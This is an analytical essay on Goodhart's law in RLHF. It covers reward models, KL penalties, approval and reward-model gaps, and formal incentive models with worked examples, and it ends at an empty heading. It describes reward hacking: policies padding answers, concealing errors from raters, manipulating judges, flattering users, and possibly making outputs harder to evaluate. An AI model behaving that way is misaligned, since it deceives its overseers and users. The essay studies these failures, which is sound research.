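# Goodhart's law in RLHF: can larger models or better-calibrated raters close the gap to the true objective?

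## How human ratings become a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it where quality is easier to recognise than to write down as a rule, as with a helpful answer or a faithful summary. People compare texts the model has produced, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce text that the second model scores highly. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all been trained with some version of RLHF.

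The true objective is what the developers want from the model, whether or not anyone can observe it. Training instead optimizes a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the true objective. RLHF uses two proxies, one built on the other. The first is rater approval, the judgment that a human rater gives, and the second is the score from a reward model, which imitates the raters. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, concerns what happens to a proxy once people use it as a target. Language model researchers use the law to describe how RLHF goes wrong.

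### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate those answers. This produced the starting policy, where "policy" means a language model treated as a distribution over possible responses to each prompt. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses yield 6 and nine yield 36.

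From these comparisons the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects such numbers to choices. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The model then predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Rewards of 11 and 10 would give the same prediction, since it depends only on the difference between them. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which here is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

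The difference between two rewards is thus an estimate of the log odds that a rater will pick one response over the other. The fit does not separately measure whether a response is true or useful. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) writes the formula with an explicit noise scale that divides the difference in rewards. With a one-point difference, raising that scale from 1 to 2 lowers the predicted share of raters who choose the higher-reward response from 73 in 100 to 62. Careless raters weaken the signal in this way, but their random errors (rater noise) average out over many judgments. Rater bias, which is error in the same direction across raters, does not average out, and the formula does not distinguish it from quality. If 73 raters in 100 choose an answer because it sounds more confident, its fitted reward is one point higher than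 the other answer's at a noise scale of 1.

### Optimizing the policy

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy generates a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. No human takes part in this loop. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage.

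Left to itself, the policy could drift towards text unlike anything the raters had compared, where nobody knows what the reward model's scores are worth. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting policy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts, maximized

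R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the policy in training, π₀ the starting policy and λ the weight of the penalty (the paper's own letter for it is β). The average of that logarithm over the trained policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which comes out in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies coincide. A policy that dropped responses making up half of its former probability and doubled the probability of all the rest would stand at log 2, or 0.69 nats, from its start.

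There is a simpler way to optimize that changes no parameters at all. In best-of-n sampling the developer draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The KL divergence of this procedure has a closed form:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 10, that is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and, in one test, n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), so 60 times as many samples added only about four nats.

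In this literature, KL divergence is the usual but rough measure of optimization pressure, meaning how far training or selection pushes the policy towards high proxy scores. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization, and they note that changes to a policy can increase KL without affecting the reward. They advise against using KL to compare optimization methods, though it ranks runs within a single method well.

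Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. These methods still optimize for a proxy, the comparisons themselves, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found overoptimization there as well.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a pattern found in past statistics is liable to break down as soon as the authorities rely on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used the wording that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, drawing on a chapter that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. Donald Campbell had formulated much the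 same idea about social indicators, arguably before Goodhart. In both Goodhart's wording and Strathern's, the measure becomes less useful, but the thing measured does not necessarily get worse.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) states the adage more precisely, as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimization. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which have counterparts in rated text.

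The regressional variant can arise from random error alone. Suppose a hundred summaries each receive one hurried rating. The top-rated summary is probably good, but its rating was probably also too generous, so its true quality will tend to fall short of its score. Gao and colleagues calculate the expected shortfall when quality and error are independent and normally distributed. A summary's expected advantage in true quality is its advantage in score multiplied by Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)), where X is true quality and Z is the error. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a summary that scores two points above average is expected to be one point better than average.

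In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, optimization produces answers outside the range where the proxy tracks the true objective. If longer answers were consistently better among those that raters compared, a reward model trained on those comparisons will keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues give this example and report that they had seen it happen, with optimized policies writing very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

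Length also illustrates the causal variant, in which proxy and goal move together only because something else drives both. Informative answers tend to be longer, and raters like them because they are informative. A policy that pads its answers makes them longer without adding information. Unlike the extremal case, padding fails even at ordinary lengths.

In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. An example would be a policy that hides a mistake because raters mark down visible ones. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for such strategies and warned that their results might not apply to models capable of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists concealed errors and manipulation of the judge among the typical patterns. In a trained policy, this variant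 is hard to distinguish from the others because the training itself creates the incentive to exploit the measure.

### Two gaps

Suppose a user asks why a spreadsheet total is wrong. One answer, two sentences long, correctly identifies a hidden row as the cause and suggests checking for it. Another, a fluent and confident paragraph, wrongly blames rounding. The rater cannot open the spreadsheet and picks the confident answer. This difference between the true objective and rater approval is the approval gap. A reward model that predicted the rater's choice perfectly would also score the wrong answer higher.

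Suppose a third answer also identifies the hidden row but pads the explanation with general advice about spreadsheets. Raters who see it beside the short correct answer prefer the short one. The reward model, trained on data in which longer answers mostly won, scores the padded one higher. The raters judged well, but the reward model failed to reproduce their judgment. This difference between rater approval and the reward model's score is the reward-model gap.

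Wang and colleagues define a single "proxy gap", r* − r̃, where r* is the true objective and r̃ the proxy reward. Write a for rater approval, suppose for the sake of argument that all three quantities share a scale, and the proxy gap splits in two:

r* − r̃ = (r* − a) + (a − r̃).

The approval gap is r* − a, and the reward-model gap is a − r̃. A perfect reward model would eliminate the second gap but leave the first unchanged. The gaps can also have opposite signs, so a reward model that misses some of the raters' bias can be closer to the true objective than the raters' approval is. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, describes the same layering when he calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" (*Lecture 9*).

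Both gaps occur in practice. Stiennon and colleagues report that in a predecessor of their project, raters judged the summaries to be high quality while researchers judged them fairly poor. This was an approval gap, with the researchers' judgment standing for the true objective. The team responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, and raters came to agree with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A reward-model gap remained. When people made small edits that improved a summary, the team's larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of human raters preferred it (84.1%). When the edit also shortened the summary, the rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for the humans.

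InstructGPT's approval gap had more ordinary causes. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the users meant. The team also changed the rating standard. It put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". No reward model, however large, could have learned the later standard from the earlier judgments.

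The reward-model gap is also easier to measure than the approval gap. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they call the gold reward, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. The fixed model can score any number of responses, so the reward-model gap can be measured to any precision. The setup leaves out the approval gap, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation, so gold-reward experiments provide evidence only about the reward-model gap.

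Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model memorizes its training examples and does worse on fresh examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy earns more reward even on fresh prompts, but the reward no longer matches what users want. He therefore calls overoptimization a measurement problem rather than a generalization problem. That description fits the approval gap well. It fits the reward-model gap less well, because Gao and colleagues suspect that the worst damage comes from reward models scoring text outside their training distribution, which is a failure of the reward model, not the policy, to generalize. More data might plausibly fix that failure, but it would not fix the approval gap, where the standard itself is wrong.

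### Three claims that share a name

People who cite Goodhart's law against RLHF may mean that some gap always remains, that the gap widens under optimization pressure, or that the model ends up doing worse on the true objective than before training. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, and none implies the next.

Some gap always remains, almost by definition. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided", because an inexact measure must diverge from the goal at the extremes. But this would be true even if the gap were too small for anyone to notice.

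The gap between score and true quality can widen under optimization pressure while true quality steadily improves. In the example with equal variances, a response that scores two points above average has a true quality one point above average, and a response that scores four points above average has a true quality two points above. The gap grows from one point to two, but the second response is still better. Gao and colleagues conclude that if this well-behaved regressional error were the only kind, the gold reward could only rise with the proxy. In their experiments it rose and later fell, so either the errors were less well behaved or another of the four variants was at work.

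The claim that training leaves the true objective worse than before is by far the strongest. It goes beyond overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the gold or true reward falls, which Aouad and colleagues describe as an extreme form of Goodhart's law. A policy that gains ten points of true reward and then loses three has overoptimized but is still seven points better than when it started. The strongest claim holds only if it loses more than ten. A decline that severe is possible, at least for rater approval. Under heavy optimization, one of Stiennon and colleagues' early reward models ended up anti-correlated with raters' preferences.

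Training on an imperfect proxy can still improve a model a great deal. Both gaps existed when InstructGPT was trained, yet raters preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. On tasks where the answer should have drawn only on the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Asking whether larger models or better-calibrated raters can close the gap to the true objective therefore combines several questions. "Larger" may refer to the reward model, which has to reproduce rater approval, or to the policy, which is trained to score highly. Calibration is how closely raters' judgments and stated confidence match the standard they should be applying, so improving it changes approval itself, before any model has learned from it. Each remedy may affect one gap but not the other. It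 may remove the gap it affects, slow that gap's growth under optimization pressure, or only delay the point at which the true objective begins to fall.

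## The argument that training favours what is measured

One argument holds that neither larger models nor better raters can close the gap completely. The quality of an answer has many dimensions, such as accuracy, clarity, brevity and honesty about uncertainty, and ratings capture only some of them. Training makes the model respond to the ratings, and the model's effort is limited, so putting more into one dimension leaves less for the others. Dimensions that nobody rates therefore receive less effort than the developers would want. None of these premises depends on the model's size or the raters' skill, so if the premises hold, the conclusion applies to large models and careful raters too.

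A dimension can go unrated because raters cannot judge it or because the reward model fails to learn their judgment. The formal versions of the argument treat both cases alike, so below I call a dimension "rated" if it affects the training target and "unrated" if it does not.

### From teachers' pay to machine learning

The argument comes from the economics of employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone when it can measure only some parts of the job. One example is the dispute over tying teachers' pay to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that incentive pay affects how workers divide their attention among duties as well as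 motivating them to work hard. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

In the formal version, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which tests measure with some error, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The school pays a bonus of α per unit of measured performance. The best bonus is

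α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + ρσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the school's benefits from slightly more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. C is the teacher's private cost of effort and its subscripts mark second derivatives, so C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. ρ is the teacher's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If the tasks compete for the teacher's time, C₁₂ is positive, which lowers the best bonus and can make it negative. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus rises.

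Holmstrom and Milgrom also work through an extreme case, a contract for remodelling a house. The homeowner cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, yet the job is worthless without them, and the contractor can shift effort freely between tasks. The best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. This result depends on the paper's explicit assumption that people do some good work without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom still find that a bonus is often worth paying when the employer weighs the extra effort it brings against the attention it diverts.

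In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to machine learning. He contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. A campaigner can persuade Bob by trial and error, because they can see which messages work, but helping him decide requires understanding why advice is good. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than other goals, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the difference by letting people try a huge number of strategies. He allows that people will fix their proxies for a while, until doing so becomes too complicated for human reasoning.

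Christiano's post is a forecast about companies, police forces and legislatures, and is not based on a formal model. In the discussion below the post, he said that in his median outcome, people solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe. He also claims that a more powerful optimizer worsens the neglect of what is not measured, which is the important point for RLHF.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of that claim. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot maximizes a proxy that includes only some of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so once these run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could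 lower one of the missing attributes slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and score higher.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which can reach 20 when all four attributes equal 5. Further shifts still raise the proxy but lower the total. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimization ends with about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two, a total of 14.1, which is lower than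 at the start.

The damage is limited if attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers cases where they can fall much further. If any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, optimizing a fixed, incomplete proxy can push true value below any given level, provided some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical conditions, are enough to guarantee this.

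The theorem assumes that the proxy never changes, that optimization runs to its limit and that every attribute competes with every other. RLHF developers depart from at least the second assumption when they penalize distance from the starting policy or stop training early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the person can update the proxy to always cover the attributes that currently matter most, true value rises at each step until the leading attributes matter equally, provided the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for the person to correct it. The person therefore has to know which attributes matter most at each moment.

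### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework directly to AI training. They begin with axioms that they believe no alignment researcher could deny:

1. Quality is a vector (q₁, …, q_N) of at least two dimensions, none of them negative.
2. Evaluation is finite. It maps the N dimensions of quality onto K dimensions, where K is smaller than N.
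3. Optimization is effective, meaning that the model's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. Resources are finite. The efforts e₁, …, e_N are non-negative and add up to no more than a budget B.
5. Tools interact. With T tools, where T is at least 2, there are at least T + φT(T−1)/2 dimensions of quality, and φ, the share of tool pairs whose interaction matters, is greater than zero and at most one.

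The main result uses only the first four. True value is the sum of w_i·q_i, where w_i is the developers' weight on dimension i. Effort turns into quality through a function q_i = g_i(e_i), which gives zero quality for zero effort and diminishing returns after that. The policy behaves as if it maximized the same sum with different weights, which Wang and Huang call effective weights:

w̃_i = γr_i + (1 − γ)w_i for rated dimensions,

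w̃_i = (1 − γ)w_i for unrated dimensions.

r_i is the positive weight that the evaluation gives to a rated dimension, and γ is Wang and Huang's "alignment gap". (They write it as λ, which already appears in the penalty formula for RLHF.) γ is a number between 0 and 1, not a distance like the approval gap. At γ = 0 the policy would optimise the true objective, and at γ = 1 it would optimise only the score.

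Proposition 1 assumes that γ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and that at least one dimension is unrated. It has three parts:

Each unrated dimension receives no more effort than under the best allocation, and strictly less if both allocations give every dimension some effort.

(b) The policy's allocation differs from the best one.

(c) True value is lower than it could have been with the same budget.

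The proof compares the effective weights with the true ones. At an optimum, the last unit of effort brings the same weighted return in every dimension, since otherwise moving some effort would help. The ratio of effective to true weight is 1 − γ for unrated dimensions and 1 − γ + γr_i/w_i, which is always larger, for rated ones. Suppose an unrated dimension received at least as much effort as under the best allocation. Because weighted returns are equal, every rated dimension, whose relative weight has risen, would then receive more than under the best allocation, and no other unrated dimension would receive less. The total would exceed the budget. So every unrated dimension must receive less effort than under the best allocation. Diminishing returns make the best allocation unique, so true value must be lower.

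Parts (b) and (c) also require both allocations to give every dimension some effort, although Wang and Huang don't state this condition. If the only unrated dimension is worth so little that even the best allocation gives it no effort, the policy may make the same choice as the developers would.

### One rating for two dimensions

Suppose developers give clarity and accuracy a weight of 1 each, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. Raters can judge only clarity, but they judge it perfectly, and the reward model gives it the correct weight of 1. The alignment gap is 0.5.

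The effective weight w̃ is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 on clarity and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on accuracy. At effort e, the marginal return is w̃/(2√e), so the returns are equal when clarity receives four times as much effort as accuracy. The policy therefore puts 80% of its effort into clarity and 20% into accuracy, although the best split is 50/50.

| Budget | Split (clarity/accuracy) | Clarity | Accuracy | True value |
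|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50/50 (best) | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| 1 | 80/20 (policy) | 0.894 | 0.447 | 1.342 |
| 4 | 50/50 (best) | 1.414 | 1.414 | 2.828 |
| 4 | 80/20 (policy) | 1.789 | 0.894 | 2.683 |

Quadrupling the budget, which stands here for a more capable model, leaves the policy 5.1% short of the best it could do, the same gap as before. Yet accuracy doubles from 0.447 to 0.894, so the larger model is more accurate than the smaller one would have been even at its best. Greater capacity can therefore raise an unrated quality while leaving its share of the effort just as distorted. More careful raters would not close the gap, because the current raters already judge clarity correctly and any positive weight on clarity draws effort away from accuracy.

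The constant 5.1% loss comes from the square root, which has no upper limit. Many qualities do have one. An answer to an arithmetic question, for example, cannot improve once it is correct. If 1 − exp(−e), which levels off at 1, replaces the square root and everything else stays the same, the loss is 9.4% with a budget of 1, 0.9% with a budget of 4 and 0.04% with a budget of 10. Proposition 1 still holds, because the loss never reaches zero, but a large enough model would make it too small to notice.

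Wang and Huang propose a distortion index, D_i = w̃_i/w_i, to predict before deployment which dimensions a policy will neglect. They state that a rated dimension receives too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. The example contradicts this, because clarity has an index of exactly 1 and still receives 80% of the effort. If the reward model had given clarity a weight of only 0.8, its index would have been 0.9 and its share of effort 76%, still well above one half. The allocation depends on how a dimension's index compares with those of the other dimensions, so the cut-off at 1 has no special meaning.

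Measuring the index is also harder than Wang and Huang suggest. They propose to find r_i by differentiating the reward model, but a reward model takes text as its input, not a list of qualities. Someone must first produce texts that differ only in accuracy, for example. Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the internals of reward models, includes a version of the index that scores how well a set of test probes covers each dimension. Nadaf's listed experiments do not test whether the index predicts what a trained policy neglects, but they do give reason for caution about reading weights off a model's internals. In two widely used reward models, each internal component's apparent contribution did not predict the effect of altering it (average rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03).

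### Where the premises can fail

The same work often improves both rated and unrated qualities, but the argument assumes that they compete for effort. For example, setting out a calculation clearly can expose the errors in it. Suppose, in the square-root example with a budget of 1, that each unit of effort on clarity does as much for accuracy as half a unit aimed at accuracy directly. The best allocation then puts all the effort into clarity, and so does the policy, so there is no distortion even though raters still cannot see accuracy. If each unit on clarity does only as much for accuracy as a fifth of a unit aimed at it directly, the best allocation puts 69% of the effort into clarity. The policy still puts in all of it, and the loss is 3.5%.

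Wang and Huang acknowledge such spillovers but argue that under-investment persists as long as some unrated dimension is imperfectly correlated with every rated one. The half-unit case is a counterexample, because direct effort could still improve accuracy independently of clarity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude complementary qualities by assumption, since every attribute in their model uses up resources. Holmstrom and Milgrom's earlier model allows for them through the sign of C₁₂. For language models, complementarity may be the most serious objection to the argument. The drop in fabrication from GPT-3 to InstructGPT may be an example of it, although raters who noticed fabrications and marked them down may have caused part of the drop.

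Complementarity in what the developers value has the opposite effect, because a clear answer may be useless if it is wrong. If true value were the product of clarity and accuracy instead of their sum, the same 80/20 split would lose 20% of the best possible value, not 5.1%. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's remodelling contract, an extreme case of this kind, the best bonus was zero.

Raters may also detect an unrated quality indirectly. For example, they might be unable to verify a medical claim but could notice that an answer contradicts itself. If their ratings reflect accuracy at half its true weight, its effective weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the split becomes 64/36, and the loss falls from 5.1% to 1.0%. Seeing a hidden quality even partially can therefore remove most of the distortion, which is a reason to extend what raters can see. This helps only if ratings rise with accuracy itself, rather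 than with a sign of it such as a confident tone.

Limited effort matters less where the rated and unrated qualities directly conflict. A user who holds a false belief may be pleased to hear it confirmed, and one answer cannot both confirm and correct it, however much computation is available. Wang and Huang present flattery as over-investment in user satisfaction, but their model allows only positive reward weights, so it cannot represent raters who penalize an unwelcome truth. If raters penalized accuracy with a weight of −1 in the two-dimension example, its effective weight would be zero, so the policy would put no effort into accuracy at any budget and greater capacity would bring no benefit.

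Proposition 1 assumes that the alignment gap, γ, is above zero and derives the distortion from it, without explaining why training should leave γ at any particular value. With the square-root functions and equal weights, a gap of 0.1 reduces true value by 0.1%, while a gap of 0.9 reduces it by 22.6%. Wang and Huang suggest estimating γ by comparing how a model behaves with and without evaluation. But a model that had learned to flatter everyone would behave the same way in both conditions, so the test would give an alignment gap of zero.

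γ is also hard to apply to RLHF because a real language model does not pursue the true objective perfectly before RLHF. In Wang and Huang's model, the policy does so at γ = 0, so an incomplete rating can only do harm. Yet Wang and Huang list RLHF among the ways to reduce the alignment gap, even though its ratings are also the source of the distortion. They do not model how the same ratings teach a policy some of what developers want and divert it from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer faces a similar trade-off, since a bonus can increase total effort.

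Evaluation may also improve as models do. Carl Shulman replied to Christiano's post that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as the manipulation caused by maximizing clicks. Wang and Huang expect the opposite, because more capable models produce more complicated outputs that are harder to assess. They conjecture that beyond some level of capability a model will put effort into making its outputs harder to evaluate, and that true value may then fall as capability rises. They say they have not proved this. Neither prediction follows from the first four axioms, which do not specify how coverage changes with capability.

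### Coverage when tools multiply

Wang and Huang make a stronger claim about agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each tool adds a dimension to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact, since the output of one may be the wrong input for the other. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. If the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than that, and each dimension requires at least some fixed amount, the share of dimensions covered must tend to zero as tools are added.

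The arithmetic is correct, but it is little guide to coverage at any particular number of tools. Suppose one pair in ten interacts and the developers can evaluate five dimensions for every tool. With 10 tools there are about 15 dimensions, and the developers can cover them all. With 100 tools there are 595, and they can cover 84%. Coverage collapses only at much larger numbers, falling to about 10% with 1,000 tools. Coverage also counts every dimension equally. If most interactions between tools hardly matter to the user, an evaluation could miss nearly all of them and still capture most of the true objective.

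One objection is that a single check on the finished task covers many interactions at once. If a program compiles and gives the right output, the tools that produced it probably worked together. Wang and Huang answer that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, however complicated the evaluator, and so loses the most information. But a single score equal to true value would cause no distortion, since maximizing it would maximize the true objective. Whether a score responds correctly to each quality matters more than how many numbers it contains. Every reward model in standard RLHF returns one number, yet the one in Wang and Huang's own example of flattery responds to both accuracy and satisfaction.

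Falling coverage also does not necessarily make the distortion worse. Wang and Huang conclude that it does, but they cite Proposition 1, which proves only that some distortion exists. The square-root example can be extended to many equally valued dimensions, with the alignment gap still at 0.5 and every rated dimension at its correct weight. If a share c of the dimensions is rated, the policy achieves (1 + c)/√(1 + 3c) of the best possible value. The loss peaks at 5.7% when a third of the dimensions are rated and then shrinks as coverage falls, to 0.5% when one in a hundred is rated. At that level of coverage, the policy underweights almost all dimensions equally, and the few rated ones take less than 4% of its effort.

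The result reverses if the total reward weight stays fixed while coverage falls, so that each rated dimension counts for more. With the total equal to the sum of the true weights, the loss is 45% when a tenth of the dimensions are rated and 80% when a hundredth are. This case may be closer to RLHF, which trains the policy to raise a single score regardless of how many qualities feed into it. Wang and Huang's axioms are consistent with either case. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model more tools and measuring its quality on dimensions that nobody evaluates, which would help to decide between the two cases, but they do not report having run this experiment.

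### Which claim the argument supports

The argument supports the weakest of the three claims about Goodhart's law, that some gap always remains, if two conditions hold. The policy must give some weight to the score itself, and an unrated quality worth some effort must compete with the rated ones. Under those conditions, neither a larger budget nor correct ratings of the visible qualities can remove the gap entirely. A better reward model or better raters can still shrink it by making more qualities count towards the score.

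Whether the gap widens under optimization pressure depends on what training changes. If training raises the alignment gap and leaves the budget fixed, true value can only fall or stay the same, because the policy gives up more of the true objective for score. But if training or scaling also raises the budget, true value can rise or fall. In the square-root example, raising the budget from 1 to 4 doubles the absolute loss, from 0.07 to 0.15, but leaves the percentage loss unchanged. Where quality has a ceiling, both the absolute and percentage losses shrink as the budget grows.

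Wang and Huang's proposition compares the trained policy with the best use of the same budget, not with the policy before training, so it does not establish that training makes a model worse. Even in the least favourable comparison, where the starting policy already divides its effort perfectly, an 11% larger budget makes up for the total value lost to an 80/20 split. Restoring accuracy to its original level takes two and a half times the budget, so a model can improve overall while an unrated quality gets worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do show an outcome worse than the starting point, but only when a robot optimizes a fixed proxy to the limit in a world where every quality competes with every other. Experiments on policies of different sizes can help to show whether RLHF raises a model's competence faster than it diverts effort towards the score.

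## When a small error in the reward becomes a large loss

Better raters and better reward models both reduce error in the reward. How much this helps depends on which responses the reward model still misjudges. If it overrates one response in a million, its measured accuracy barely changes, but a policy trained to maximize the reward may learn to give that response every time.

### If every score is nearly right

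Suppose the proxy reward r̃ is within ε of the true reward r* for every possible response to every prompt. Write J*(π) for the average true reward of a policy π and J̃(π) for its average proxy reward. Averaging cannot enlarge the error, so J* and J̃ differ by at most ε for any policy. If π* is the policy with the highest true reward and π̃ the one with the highest proxy reward, then

J*(π̃) ≥ J̃(π̃) − ε ≥ J̃(π*) − ε ≥ J*(π*) − 2ε.

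The outer steps use the error bound, and the middle one holds because no policy has a higher proxy reward than π̃. Perfectly optimizing the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of true reward, however capable the policy. If every score on a ten-point scale is within 0.1 of the true score, the loss is at most 0.2. The loss gets close to 2ε when the proxy scores the best response ε too low and scores a response that is almost 2ε worse ε too high.

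The bound also implies that if training raises the average proxy reward by more than 2ε, the average true reward rises by at least the excess over 2ε.

In RLHF, the bound has a term for each of the two gaps. If rater approval is within ε_a of the true objective and the reward model is within ε_m of rater approval, the loss is at most 2(ε_a + ε_m). Even if the reward model matches rater approval exactly, the loss can still be as large as 2ε_a.

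### Why a low average error is not enough

Training fits the reward model to comparisons between sampled responses, which lowers its average error over those samples. A response that the starting policy almost never gives barely affects that average, so the error on it can stay large.

A low average error in the reward still limits the error after optimization if the optimization is mild. Let δ be the average size of the error over the starting policy's responses. Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely as before, because each of the n draws has only the original chance of producing it. The average error over the selected responses is therefore at most nδ. With δ = 0.01 on a ten-point scale, best-of-10 has an average error of at most 0.1. For best-of-1,000 the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing on that scale. Reducing δ tenfold allows ten times as many samples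 with the same bound.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Joshua Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses to a prompt. The proxy reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that the preference data favor.

| Response | Starting probability | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
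| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On the starting policy's responses, this proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability, and when two sampled responses differ, it ranks them correctly 92% of the time. But C, the worst response, has the highest proxy reward. A policy that maximizes the proxy without restraint always gives C, so average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

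A KL penalty changes the outcome. With a penalty of weight λ, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r̃/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. For Gans's three responses this gives:

| Penalty weight λ | KL divergence (nats) | Share of C | Proxy reward | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
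| 0.03 | 0.64 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| No penalty | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, while true acceptability rises and then falls, as the gold reward did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The policy becomes worse than the starting policy only when λ drops below about 0.008.

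As 1/λ increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward over the current policy's responses, so the turning point comes where that covariance reaches zero. At first the policy mainly shifts from B to A, which the proxy ranks correctly. Once B has almost disappeared, the remaining responses are A and C, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order. The proxy's accuracy on the starting policy's responses therefore predicts the effect of the first steps of training but not of the later ones.

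### Random error alone

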